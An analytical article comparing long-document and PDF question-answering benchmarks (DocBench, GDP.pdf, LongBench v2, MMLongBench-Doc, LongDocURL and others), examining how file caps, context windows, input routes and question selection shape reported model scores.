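In Wisedocs' calibration sample, the Claude and GPT judges agreed on accuracy 12.9% of the time at first, and 62.3% of the time after Wisedocs rewrote the instructions. Random yes-or-no verdicts would agree about half the time, so the sample may have contained mostly disputed answers, or the figures may be corrected for chance. Either way, the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the marks. In this test, Claude tended to pass answers that got the overall story right, while GPT-5.5 penalised small omissions.

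Feng and colleagues also grade the evidence behind each answer. For each DocScope question, the model must list the pages it relied on, draw a box around the relevant part of each page, state the facts it found there and then answer. Human annotators did the same beforehand. Software compares the model's page numbers with theirs, and LLM judges grade the boxes, facts and answer. The judges grade boxes and facts only on pages that the model identified correctly, so missing a page does not lower those scores too.

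The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.9% of questions correctly, but its boxes scored only 39.7 out of 100 on the strict measure. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of correct answers backed by complete evidence, at 29%. Another 52% of its correct answers had partly reliable evidence, and 19% had completely unreliable evidence. A model may use a passage and then draw the box badly, so incomplete evidence does not prove that it guessed. Still, a user who checks the cited evidence will often fail to find support for a correct answer.

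Feng and colleagues also tested where answers go wrong by giving models parts of the annotators' evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which normally answered about 70% correctly, gained only 4.1 points when it was told the right pages. When it was also given the right facts, it reached 92.0%. For this model, finding the page was a smaller problem than reading it correctly, which fits Pottanigari and colleagues' finding of a negligible difference between evidence pages and whole documents. Weaker models gained more from being told the right pages. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, gained 11.6 points.

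### Human scores and newer models

Bai and colleagues had a second person answer each LongBench v2 question, with search tools and the option to give up after 15 minutes. These reviewers got 53.7% right, and the best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 57.7%. With 503 questions, the sampling error is about plus or minus four points, so the two were roughly level. The human score is also lower than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers sent back any question that a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes. Reviewers who gave up after 15 minutes had also spent very little time on a text of 54,000 words.

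AA-LCR's questions were hard, and human testers usually got 40% to 60% of them right on the first attempt. The testers mostly agreed with the correct answers once they saw them, and every question was answered correctly by at least one tester. In August 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69%. By mid-November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 first with 88.7%. That score is on version 1.1 of the test, so better models may not account for all of the 20-point rise. With scores this high, the test has little room left to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among legacy evaluations by late October 2026, when the firm's main index included GDP.pdf, a test on long professional PDFs.

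MLCR-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of the medical benchmark. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. The firm runs 60 questions three times each, so the gap between first and second place is four answers out of 180. Current models rarely state anything wrong about these records, but they leave out a lot. The highest accuracy was 98.9%, for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the highest completeness was 64.8%, for Sonnet 5.5.

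These scores can't be compared with the ones Wisedocs published in August, when Claude Fable 5 led with 64.4%. That would still be the top score in November if the marking, questions and list of models had stayed the same.

### Length and difficulty vary together

The difference between a model's scores on short and long documents doesn't measure the effect of length alone if the questions on long documents are also harder. Suppose a model answers 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, whatever the document's length. If three-quarters of the questions on short documents are easy, it scores 70% on them. If only a quarter of the questions on long documents are easy, it scores 50% on those, a 20-point drop caused entirely by the harder questions.

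pdfQA illustrates the problem. On the questions written by GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b averaged 4.56 out of 5 for files shorter than the median and 4.23 for longer ones. For the much smaller llama3-8b, the averages were 3.79 and 3.20. (The researchers had already dropped files above 128,000 tokens.) But both models also did best on research papers and worse on annual reports, which were far longer than academic papers in the collection by Zou and colleagues. The "long" half of pdfQA therefore probably contains more financial tables, which the models found harder than text. Schimanski and colleagues report length and file type one at a time, so their figures cannot separate the two.

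In LongBench v2, scores are sometimes higher on longer texts. On texts under 32,000 words, from 32,000 to 128,000 and above 128,000, o1-preview scored 62.6%, 53.5% and 58.1%. Human reviewers scored 47.2%, 59.1% and 53.7%, doing worst on the shortest texts. The kinds of task differ between the length groups. The median academic document in the single-document questions has 14,000 words, and the median code repository has 167,000. Bai and colleagues therefore warn against comparing one model's scores across length groups and recommend comparing models within a group. However, they also cite the models' weaker results on medium-length texts as a reason to work on reasoning over longer inputs, which partly goes against this advice.

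In Loong, GPT-4o's average score fell from 70.4 on the shortest inputs to 58.4, 47.0 and 31.1 on successively longer ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the model's real capacity is well below its stated 128,000 tokens. However, most or all of the inputs in the two longest groups exceed that window, so some documents never reached the model, and the decline is weaker evidence that length matters than it first appears. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a window of a million tokens, received every document in full, and its results depend heavily on the type of question.

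| Tokens in the input | One document holds the evidence | Comparison | Sorting into groups | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 75.0 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 76.5 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 64.9 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 81.3 | 44.7 | 39.9 | 58.4 |
| 200,000 to 250,000 | 62.2 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 68.5 |

Scores in the first column rise up to 200,000 tokens and then drop, whereas they should fall steadily if length alone made reading harder. The comparison and sorting scores fall at every step, but longer inputs in those tasks probably contain more documents to compare or sort, which makes the task itself bigger. Scores on the chain questions recover at the longest lengths. Each cell covers a limited number of questions, so some of these changes may be noise.

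Document length can also affect accuracy through the position of the evidence. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when the pages with evidence were far apart or split into several clusters, and this effect was clearer than that of the number of evidence pages. Evidence can be farther apart in a longer document, so a benchmark with more long documents will tend to have more scattered evidence, and its scores will reflect both length and scatter.

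Some benchmarks avoid the problem by not comparing lengths. AA-LCR's document sets average between 92,000 and 117,000 tokens in every category, which leaves little variation in length to study. KG-QAGen deliberately varies difficulty rather than length, within one type of document. This doesn't fully separate the two, because the hardest templates only work for agreements in which people or organisations hold several roles, and those may well be the longer agreements.

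In Wisedocs' data, the shortest medical cases had the lowest accuracy, so a simple plot of score against length would have made models appear to do better on longer documents. To get a clearer trend, Wisedocs separated the hardest cases from the simple ones and added irrelevant pages to the same cases.

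## Tests of products that take an uploaded file

Most of the benchmarks described so far give models text that researchers have already extracted. Someone who uploads a PDF to a chat app also depends on the app's file limit, how it extracts text, and whether it loads the whole document or searches it. DocBench, published by Zou and colleagues in 2024, and GDP.pdf, released in April 2026 by Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, start from the raw PDF and so test these steps together with the model.

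### DocBench: 229 PDFs and 22 systems

DocBench's 229 PDFs are all public, and many are well known. Zou and colleagues collected highly cited papers on language processing, annual reports of the world's largest companies, US government reports, legal reports from the Library of Congress and front pages of the *New York Times*. The longest file has 598,302 tokens of text.

The 1,102 questions are of four types. Text-only questions (37.4%) can be answered from a passage. Multimodal questions (27.9%), such as how many users Bank of America's digital assistant gained between 2018 and 2019, require a table or figure. Metadata questions (23.4%) are about the file itself, such as how many times a report mentions "scientific ethics". The remaining 11.3% are unanswerable.

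GPT-4 wrote the text-only questions, and a version that processes images wrote the multimodal ones. Two annotators wrote about 350 more by hand, mainly metadata and unanswerable questions. Seven professionals then reviewed the questions in their own fields.

GPT-4 also marked the answers as right or wrong. To check its marking, Zou and colleagues had people mark 200 answers, 40 from each of five systems, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 98%. GPT-3.5 agreed on only 67%, because it marked 136 answers right, while people marked 90 right. Plain text matching marked all 200 answers wrong, so it agreed with people only on the 110 (55%) that they also marked wrong. None of the five systems used an OpenAI model, so the check can't show whether GPT-4 marks answers from OpenAI models more leniently.

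Even when it wasn't given the documents, GPT-4 answered 19.1% of the questions correctly, including 40.8% of the text-only ones. It did best on the newspaper front pages (32.6%) and worst on the annual reports (10.8%) and academic papers (10.9%). Part of every DocBench score therefore comes from what a model learned in training.

The 22 systems were seven products that accept uploads and 15 parse-then-read pipelines, each built on a different language model. People answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, and the best product, Moonshot AI's KimiChat, reached 70.9%. On multimodal questions, a system had to find the right chart, read the right values and calculate the answer. One question asked for the percentage change in the number of a company's offshore stores, which rose from 326 to 390. KimiChat did not find the chart. Claude 3 found it but read 288 and 348, and GPT-4 read the correct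 numbers but calculated 12.8% instead of 19.6%.

### File caps and accuracy

The paper's results table lists each product's maximum file size next to its scores. The version Zou and colleagues published in 2025 adds an eighth product, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Product | File cap (MB) | All questions | Annual reports | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 150 | 46.9% | 29.9% | 58.1% |
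| KimiChat | 100 | 70.9% | 61.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 69.8% | 65.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 63.1% | 56.3% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (added in 2025) | 30 | 55.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| GLM-4 | 20 | 56.5% | 35.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 67.6% | 40.6% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 10 | 51.8% | 37.5% | 54.0% |
| People | | 81.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The product with the largest file-size cap, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, had the lowest overall score. Claude 3 Opus, with one of the two smallest caps, scored within about three points of the best. Across the original seven products, the correlation between cap and overall accuracy works out to −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. With Gemini added, it is 0.02.

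The correlation of −0.04 between file cap and score is too imprecise to show that file caps are harmless, since it covers only seven products and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.74. Leaving out Qwen-2.5 alone raises it to 0.65. On the annual reports, by far the largest files, the correlation is 0.30 with all seven products and 0.96 without Qwen-2.5. The three products with a 100 MB cap scored between 56% and 65% on those reports, while the four with caps of 10 to 30 MB scored between 35% and 43%.

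That pattern doesn't show that a larger cap helps, either. Two of the three products with a 100 MB cap are OpenAI's, and Zou and colleagues describe the third, KimiChat, as specially developed for long inputs. Each product also has its own model, extraction software, context window and perhaps search tool, any of which could explain a 20-point gap. The table lists no model version for four of the original seven products.

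A correlation is also a poor way to look for the effect of a file-size cap, because a cap affects only the files above it, which are refused or processed some other way. The average DocBench file is 2.7 MB, so most questions would probably have had the same result under a 10 MB cap as a 150 MB one. If caps had any effect, it was on a small number of large reports.

Claude 3 Opus may be a case of this. It had the best scores of any product on academic papers (73.9%) and law reports (79.1%) but scored only 40.6% on annual reports. The app may have refused reports above 10 MB, or it may have accepted them all and the model may have done badly on long financial tables. Zou and colleagues do not explain what they did with files above a cap. They told the judge to give an empty answer zero, so a refusal would look the same as a wrong answer.

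DocBench does not isolate the effect of a file-size cap because it has no pairs of files that contain the same document at sizes above and below the cap. To create such a pair, researchers could save one annual report at 8 MB and again at 12 MB, changing only the resolution of its pictures. They could then ask a product with a 10 MB cap the same questions about both files.

### When the context window is too short

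The 15 pipelines allow a better comparison because they all used the same extraction software, though their models differ. Their context windows range from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the documents range from one page to several hundred. If window size matters, models with short windows should do worse, especially on the long documents.

The table below shows the average scores of the 13 open-weight models by window size. Annual reports in DocBench average about 149,000 tokens and front pages about 2,900.

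| Context window (tokens) | Models | Annual reports | Newspaper front pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 18.4% | 55.2% |
| 8,000 | 3 | 20.5% | 80.8% |
| 16,000 | 2 | 26.8% | 80.8% |
| 32,000 | 4 | 29.2% | 77.5% |
| 128,000 | 3 | 41.7% | 71.9% |

Scores on the annual reports rise with every increase in the context window, but scores on front pages, which fit in all of these windows, don't rise beyond 8,000 tokens and even fall a little. For example, Llama-3 70B, with an 8,000-token window, scored 90.7% on front pages, the best of any open model, but only 25.3% on annual reports. ChatGLM3, less than a tenth of its size but with a 128,000-token window, scored 58.1% on front pages and 41.7% on annual reports. The other two open models with 128,000-token windows scored 38.9% and 44.4% on annual reports.

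Llama-3 70B could take in only about 5% of an average annual report, so 25.3% correct is surprisingly high. Some of those correct answers probably came from questions about the opening pages, from training knowledge, or from replies that the document didn't contain the information when the question was unanswerable.

Government reports do not fit the pattern. They average about 36,000 tokens, more than four times Llama-3 70B's window, yet the model scored 68.2% on them, again the best of the open models. Perhaps more of the questions could be answered from early pages, or from general knowledge, as GPT-4 answered 23.0% of them without the files. DocBench's evidence about the effect of window size is therefore strongest for the annual reports, which exceeded the window by the most.

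### GPT-4 by upload and by parse-then-read

Zou and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 twice, once by uploading the PDF to OpenAI's system and once by giving the model text they had extracted themselves.

| Questions | Upload | Parse-then-read |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| Annual reports | 65.3% | 47.9% |
| Newspaper front pages | 79.6% | 93.6% |
| Text-only | 87.9% | 79.1% |
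| Multimodal | 74.7% | 63.3% |
| Metadata | 50.8% | 54.3% |
| Unanswerable | 37.1% | 70.2% |

The overall scores differ by less than two points, but there are large differences in both directions between groups of questions. On the 288 questions about annual reports, uploading gave about 50 more correct answers. The text of an average annual report did not fit in GPT-4's 128,000-token context window, but OpenAI's system could work on parts of a file. In the paper's example, it finds the most cited author of a research paper by extracting the reference list and counting the names.

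On the unanswerable questions, parse-then-read got about 87 of 124 right, compared with 46 for uploading the file. Zou and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have over-tuned the model inside its product, or that GPT-4 may stick more closely to text placed directly in its prompt. Another possibility is that a search inside the file nearly always finds a passage that resembles the question, which the model then treats as evidence. Uploading doesn't have to cause this problem, since KimiChat got 71.8% of these questions right.

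In 2024, whether it was better to upload a file depended on the question. Uploading worked better for looking up a figure in a 200-page annual report, but it carried a higher risk of a made-up answer when someone was checking whether a contract contained a certain clause. The models tested have long been replaced, so these results are little help in choosing a product now.

### GDP.pdf: questions that models had already failed

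*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions on which at least two of several leading models made a major error, unlike DocBench, whose writers were not trying to defeat any model. A major error meant a materially wrong answer, a missing piece of decisive evidence or an invented claim. Professionals in ten fields, including finance, law, healthcare and construction, supplied questions from their own work, together with the original PDF. Reviewers also rejected questions that were ambiguous or that a model could answer without the document.

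This left 100 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), they cover 4,592 pages and have 1,275 grading criteria, or about 46 pages and 13 criteria per task. The average document is therefore well under the main providers' page limits.

Many tasks depend on a small detail. One gives the model a list of employers and asks for the first five to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company out of the top five, but most models ignored the footnote. Another task asks which drill features suit a particular titanium alloy. The document advises against brad-point bits, but every model recommended them, which would be reasonable advice for machining in general. In an insurance task about a collision with a motorhome, models correctly identified the driver at fault but missed the exclusions that removed the coverage.

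Surge AI sends each PDF directly to the provider, with no tools and no added context, so the provider's own document processing is part of the test. The company runs each task five times. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marks each criterion as met or not met. The judge gets neither the PDF nor the reference answer, because the criteria state exactly what a response must or must not contain.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest strict pass rate, 30.7%, and Claude Fable 5 was second with 29.8%. Three of the 17 models passed 2%. The gap between first and second place is less than one task out of 100. (Five runs of 100 tasks can only produce multiples of 0.2, so the 30.7% may come from three runs, where 92 passes out of 300 would give that figure.)

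### One missed criterion fails the task

Garre and colleagues rank models by the strict pass rate and use the mean rubric score, which gives partial credit, for finer analysis. Surge AI published both figures for 11 models in an early version of the leaderboard, and some of those figures appear below.

| Model | Strict pass rate | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.9% |
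| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 73.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12% | 69.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8% | 57.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 51.0% |

The same performance by GPT-5.5 can therefore appear as 25% or as 77%, so a reader comparing figures from two companies has to check which measure each one used. OpenAI reported 30.7% on the strict measure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Surge AI points out is one of the lowest capability scores OpenAI reported for the model. With tools, the model scored 84.6% on MMMU Pro, a general test of reasoning about images.

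Mistral Large 3 met about half of the criteria but had a pass rate near zero, so the mean score is a poor measure of finished work. The ranking of the top models can also change with the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher mean than GPT-5.5 but a lower pass rate.

The two figures together also imply that GPT-5.5's errors are concentrated in some of the tasks. If it met each criterion with a probability of 77%, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 on an average task only about 3% of the time. Its actual pass rate was 25%. Differences in rubric length would raise the 3% somewhat, but probably not that far. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 69% of the criteria on average, since (76.8 − 25) / 75 = 0.69.

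Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* includes a task that asks which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, are linked to mutations in a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria. It named the right subtype, its inheritance pattern and its symptoms, but failed the task because it also listed a related genetic condition as a separate subtype. A doctor who knows the field could correct this in seconds, so the mean score is the fairer measure for such a reader. The strict rate is a better measure for a patient or a junior employee who relies on the answer as written and would pass the error on.

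A strict pass rate also depends on how many criteria the expert divided the task into. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion passes a five-criterion task 59% of the time and a 20-criterion task 12% of the time. Strict pass rates alone are therefore not enough to compare two benchmarks with different rubric lengths.

### Two leaderboards for the same tasks

Artificial Analysis runs the same 100 tasks but prepares the files itself. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, LiteParse extracts the text of every page, using OCR where needed, and every model receives this text in full. Models that accept images also get a picture of each page at 150 dots per inch. If the input would exceed a model's context window or a provider's request limit, the firm lowers the resolution, but not below 72 dots per inch. If a provider limits the number of images, the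 firm combines two to four pages into one picture.

Artificial Analysis' setup gives every model the same extracted text, which separates the model from the provider's PDF software and allows models that take only text to be included. Surge AI's setup is closer to what happens when a developer sends a PDF to an API, but a good score may partly reflect good extraction software. Artificial Analysis' results are therefore more useful for choosing a model for your own parse-then-read system, and Surge AI's are more useful if you plan to send PDFs straight to a provider.

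For a while the two approaches gave similar results. The second column below comes from Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard earlier in the autumn of 2026. The third comes from a later version on the company's *Benchmarks* page, which shows only the top six models.

| Model | Surge AI, earlier | Surge AI, later | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | not in top six | 33.2% |
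| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.7% | not in top six | 28.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | not in top six | 26.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 30.8% | 54.8% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.4% | 53.6% | |
| Gemini 4 Neon | not listed | 53.4% | 33.4% |

Three models appear in both the earlier leaderboard and Artificial Analysis' September results, and Surge AI scored them 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than Artificial Analysis did. The provider's own PDF processing may have helped slightly, but the gaps are small enough to be noise, and the two organisations' tests may differ in other ways.

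Gemini 4 Carbon leads the later version with 56.4%, far above the earlier best of 35% for GPT-6.1 Sol. New models can't explain the rise, because Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder nearly doubled their scores at the same reasoning settings. Surge AI gives no reason on the page. Garre and colleagues write that the company re-runs the leaderboard as new "inference configurations" become available, so it may now run models differently, for example with tools. A change to the questions, the criteria or the judge could also have caused the rise.

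Artificial Analysis still ranks Gemini 4 Neon first with 33.4%, 20 points below the model's later score at Surge AI. Until Surge AI explains the change, it is safer not to compare the 56.4% with the July figure of 30.7%. Epoch AI, a research group, also publishes GDP.pdf scores, but it copies them from Surge AI's leaderboard, so they can't settle the question.

### What the selection of questions does to the results

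Garre and colleagues warn that their pass rates apply to questions chosen because models failed them, not to professional document work in general. GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.7% pass rate doesn't mean it would fail seven out of ten questions that an accountant or lawyer might ask. Estimating its failure rate on such questions would require knowing how many candidate questions the models answered well, which the paper doesn't report.

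The screening may also lower the scores of the models used for it, as with GPT-4o-mini on LongBench v2. Garre and colleagues used a pool of models instead of a fixed pair, which spreads the disadvantage across more models but doesn't remove it. The experts wrote the final criteria after the screening, so some criteria may target mistakes that the pool's models made.

While assembling the benchmark, the researchers found that length was a poor predictor of difficulty. Several of the hardest tasks are one-line questions about a single table or figure. The researchers suggest that longer context windows alone may not fix the failures, and that models need to handle tables, charts and footnotes better. This fits the examples above, where the decisive fact was usually a footnote or an exclusion.

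But the finding comes from their experience of collecting questions, and they don't report a correlation between length and scores. Keeping only the questions that models fail would also tend to hide any effect of length. Suppose models fail 20% of candidate questions on short documents and 60% of those on long ones. The screening would discard most of the short-document questions and keep those that are hard for some other reason, such as a misleading footnote. The remaining questions could then be equally difficult for short and long documents, even though length made a large difference among the candidates. Long, noisy documents with amendments were in fact among the hardest groups of tasks.

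All 100 GDP.pdf tasks are public, along with their PDFs and criteria, so newer models may have trained on them. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a companion benchmark for spreadsheets, kept 67 of its 70 tasks private to protect the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Argon's score changed between two versions of the GDP.pdf leaderboard, but training on the public tasks would not explain the change unless Google had updated the model under the same name.

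## The same questions sent by different input routes

Comparing the two GDP.pdf leaderboards can't show how much it matters how the files are prepared. A fairer test keeps the questions, model and marking the same and changes only how the files reach the model. Ak and colleagues at Amazon ran such a test in September 2026 on two public benchmarks of whole PDFs.

### The two benchmarks

For *MMLongBench-Doc*, Ma, Zang and colleagues (2024) collected 135 PDFs of reports, papers, brochures and guidebooks, averaging 47.5 pages, and wrote or revised 1,082 questions about them. Of these, 494 need one page, 365 need several, and 223 are unanswerable. Finding the coffee shop nearest to a point on a campus map, for example, requires a map and a table twelve pages apart. They dropped 94 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without the document. The project's web page, *MMLongBench Doc*, lists 1,091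 questions for the current release, so newer studies report a slightly different total.

*LongDocURL* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses 396 English PDFs of 50 to 150 pages from a web crawl. They average 85.6 pages and about 43,600 tokens of text, roughly twice the MMLongBench-Doc figures. GPT-4o drafted the questions and people checked them against the original pages. The remaining 2,325 questions cover understanding (1,243), calculation and counting (387), and locating (695), such as finding the section title that a given summary belongs under. Only two are unanswerable, so a model that always guesses instead of saying a question is unanswerable loses almost no marks, whereas on MMLongBench-Doc it could lose a fifth of them.

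When Deng and colleagues tested models that take images, they sent only 30 consecutive pages around the evidence, so those scores don't show how the models would do with a whole file.

In both benchmarks, a language model reduces the free-form reply to a short answer, and a fixed program compares that with the reference. When Ak and colleagues skipped the first step for one MMLongBench-Doc run, the score fell from 47.7% to 0.5%, because the program compares whole strings and the right answers were inside sentences.

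### Five routes

Ak and colleagues sent each question by five routes. The first was native PDF input, in which Claude's API turned every page into an image plus text. The second sent all the pages as images without the text. The third and fourth parsed the PDF before the model read it, one using PyMuPDF, which copies out plain text, and the other using MinerU, which keeps the layout of tables and headings. The fifth was retrieval, in which a search picked five pages and the model received them as images.

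The fifth route was an agent, meaning the model chose what to open. It started with the question and a catalogue of the document's sections, tables and figures, compiled by software without a language model. It could then take up to about eight steps, each time opening pages, fetching one table or figure, or searching the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it usually took two.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API and three sizes of the open-weight Qwen3.5 (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters) on their own machines. All the models ran with reasoning switched off. Failed requests scored zero. The table gives the results for Sonnet, with tokens per question averaged over successful requests.

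| Route (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | MMLongBench-Doc | Tokens | LongDocURL | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PDF | 52.2% | 80,000 | 41.4% | 150,000 |
| All pages as images | 47.7% | 32,000 | 36.0% | 44,000 |
| All text, plain | 40.4% | 21,000 | 59.5% | 51,000 |
| All text, with layout | 48.0% | 27,000 | 58.2% | 61,000 |
| Five pages, found by word search | 40.7% | 7,500 | 55.5% | 7,400 |
| Five pages, found by image search | 50.8% | 7,600 | 64.4% | 7,400 |
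| Agent | 62.5% | 20,000 | 65.9% | 21,000 |

Differences of less than about three points on MMLongBench-Doc and two on LongDocURL are within the noise.

On LongDocURL, sending five well-chosen pages scored 23 points higher than sending the complete PDF and used a twentieth of the tokens. In a separate run, sending two retrieved pages, about 3,000 tokens, scored 60.8%. The median answer took 4.9 seconds with five pages, 10.6 with the agent and 20.5 with the PDF.

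The agent's lead over retrieval is almost 12 points on MMLongBench-Doc but only 1.5 on LongDocURL, which is a tie. Extra reading doesn't explain the larger lead. Sonnet scored 50.8% with 20 retrieved pages, the same as with five, although the 20 pages came to about 27,000 tokens, more than the agent used. Retrieval did best at around ten pages, and the researchers think further pages act as distractors.

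The table's token figures leave out the search itself. For the image search, building an index takes only about 45 seconds per document on one graphics processor, and any number of questions can then use it. A more elaborate search reached 53.3% on MMLongBench-Doc, but a second model had to read up to 50 candidate pages for every question, using about 63,000 tokens. It also got worse on long documents. On LongDocURL files of 125 pages or more, it put an evidence page in the top five for 70% of questions, compared with 92% for the simple image search.

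Among the routes that send the whole document, the raw PDF scored best on MMLongBench-Doc, probably because it includes both the text and an image of each page. With text that kept the layout, Sonnet scored 61.6% on questions about tables but 25.3% on charts. With page images, it scored 51.5% on tables and 48.6% on charts. With the raw PDF, it scored 62.5% and 51.6%.

### What happened to PDFs of more than 100 pages

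The raw PDF did badly on LongDocURL because of its longer documents. The next table splits the scores by page count.

| Route | 50–75 pages | 75–100 | 100–125 | 125–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PDF, Sonnet | 57.4% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 14.8% |
| All text with layout, Sonnet | 59.3% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 55.3% |
| Five pages, image search, Sonnet | 64.3% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 62.9% |
| Agent, Sonnet | 65.7% | 66.5% | 65.3% | 66.3% |
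| All pages as images, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 55.9% |

The raw PDF's score fell 42.6 points between the shortest and the longest group, while no other row varies by more than five. Most of the loss came from requests that returned no answer, which happened for 736 of the 2,325 questions. The failure rate rose from 8% in the shortest group to 68% in the longest. Among requests that returned an answer, the score fell much less, from 62.4% to 46.7%.

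Ak and colleagues attribute this to the API's limits for the model, 32 MB and 100 pages per request. Beyond those limits, the API shrank the page images and eventually rejected the request.

The page limit doesn't explain every failure, since some documents of 50 to 75 pages also failed, well below the limit. Every raw PDF in MMLongBench-Doc went through, including 15 of more than 100 pages and one of 468. The context window is a likely second cause. Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and at the 2,050 tokens per page measured on shorter documents, a 121-page PDF would need about 248,000. The long PDFs that went through used about 1,540 tokens per page, or some 186,000 for 121 pages, which just fits. Part of the fall in tokens per page may therefore have occurred because only the sparser documents got through. Shrinking must have happened as well, since the 468-page file could fit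 only at about 430 tokens per page or fewer.

When Sonnet received the pages as images without text, almost no requests failed, but its score on longer documents suffered just as much. It scored 44.4% on documents under 100 pages and 20.4% on longer ones, and a user would have got no error message to explain the difference. To stay under the cap of 100 images per request, the researchers' software had packed several pages of each longer document into one image, which left only about 60 tokens per page. A 121-page document then came to roughly 7,300 tokens, fewer than five retrieved pages use. In a separate test of retrieval, limiting each page to 512 pixels, or about 276 tokens, cut the score from 50.8% to 29.6%, so a page reduced to 60 tokens is probably illegible.

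### Splitting the document did not help

A long document can be split into parts that fit. Ak and colleagues tried this on the 817 LongDocURL questions about documents of 100 pages or more. They cut each document into parts of at most 100 pages, asked Sonnet the question about each part, and had it combine the answers. This scored 19.3%, compared with 20.4% without splitting.

The researchers explain that splitting a document separates pieces of evidence that belong together, and that the combining step can't recover evidence missed in every part. They conclude that most of the loss is inherent in sending whole documents of this length as images.

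Their other results support this only for Sonnet. Qwen3.5-9B also received every page as an image and still scored 58.2% and 55.9% on the two longest groups. Losing connections between the parts of a split document can't explain much either, because a 121-page document splits into parts of 100 and 21 pages, and 47% of LongDocURL's questions need only one page.

A likelier reason is that the parts were still too long for Sonnet, whose accuracy with page images dropped sharply beyond about 50 pages. The researchers did not test shorter parts, and they tested splitting only with page images, although the paper cites the result to explain why accuracy collapsed with raw PDFs. Raw PDFs mostly failed because the request went unanswered, so splitting them might well help. Sonnet scored 57.4% on PDFs of 50 to 75 pages.

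### Smaller models gained less from the agent

The agent worked well with Sonnet but not with the smaller models. The table compares three routes for all four models. The image search (ColQwen2.5) is the same for each, so Sonnet's retrieval scores differ slightly from those in the first table.

| Model | MMLongBench-Doc: all images | Five pages | Agent | LongDocURL: all images | Five pages | Agent |
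|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.6% | 51.2% | 47.1% | 56.9% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.9% | 54.1% | 49.7% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.8% | 56.5% | 61.6% | not run in full | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 36.0% | 64.1% | 65.9% |

On MMLongBench-Doc, the two smallest models scored about six points lower as agents than when they received every page. The 27B model scored 2.8 points higher as an agent, which is within the noise. On LongDocURL, Ak and colleagues report that the agent beat retrieval even at the smallest sizes, but they compared it with the elaborate search that does badly on long documents. The agent's lead over the simple search in this table is less than a point.

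The smallest agent also used the most tokens, 77,000 per question on MMLongBench-Doc compared with 9,000 for five pages. It searched no more than the others, but on 36% of questions it kept running until it hit the limit of 20 model calls, nearly always after it had already submitted an answer.

Sonnet scored 5 to 11 points lower than every Qwen model on MMLongBench-Doc when it received all the pages as images. The gap was just as large on documents of 50 pages or fewer, which the API's 100-image cap did not affect, so on those documents the difference comes from the models or from how the API processes images. On longer documents, the cap may have contributed, because the researchers' own servers had no such limit.

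When the local models received a document's full text, 895 of the 2,325 LongDocURL requests failed, more than when Anthropic's API received the raw PDF. The failure rate rose from 18% in the shortest group of documents to 72% in the longest. The Qwen models' scores of 35% to 36% by this route therefore mostly reflect failed requests. On the requests that succeeded, all three sizes scored within two points of one another and of Sonnet.

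The ranking of routes may also change when reasoning is on, as it usually is in current models. In a side test on MMLongBench-Doc, reasoning added two to six points. With reasoning on and all the page images as input, Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.3%, slightly above the 27B agent without reasoning. The researchers didn't run the agent with reasoning, so they can't show that it would keep its lead.

### Higher caps and newer models

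Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and Anthropic has since raised its page cap to 600 for models with a million-token window. LongDocURL's longest document has 149 pages and would fit in that window. It would take about 800,000 tokens, including its text, even at the newest Claude models' highest image resolution of 4,784 tokens per page. The failures that made the raw PDF do badly in this study should therefore mostly disappear on a current model.

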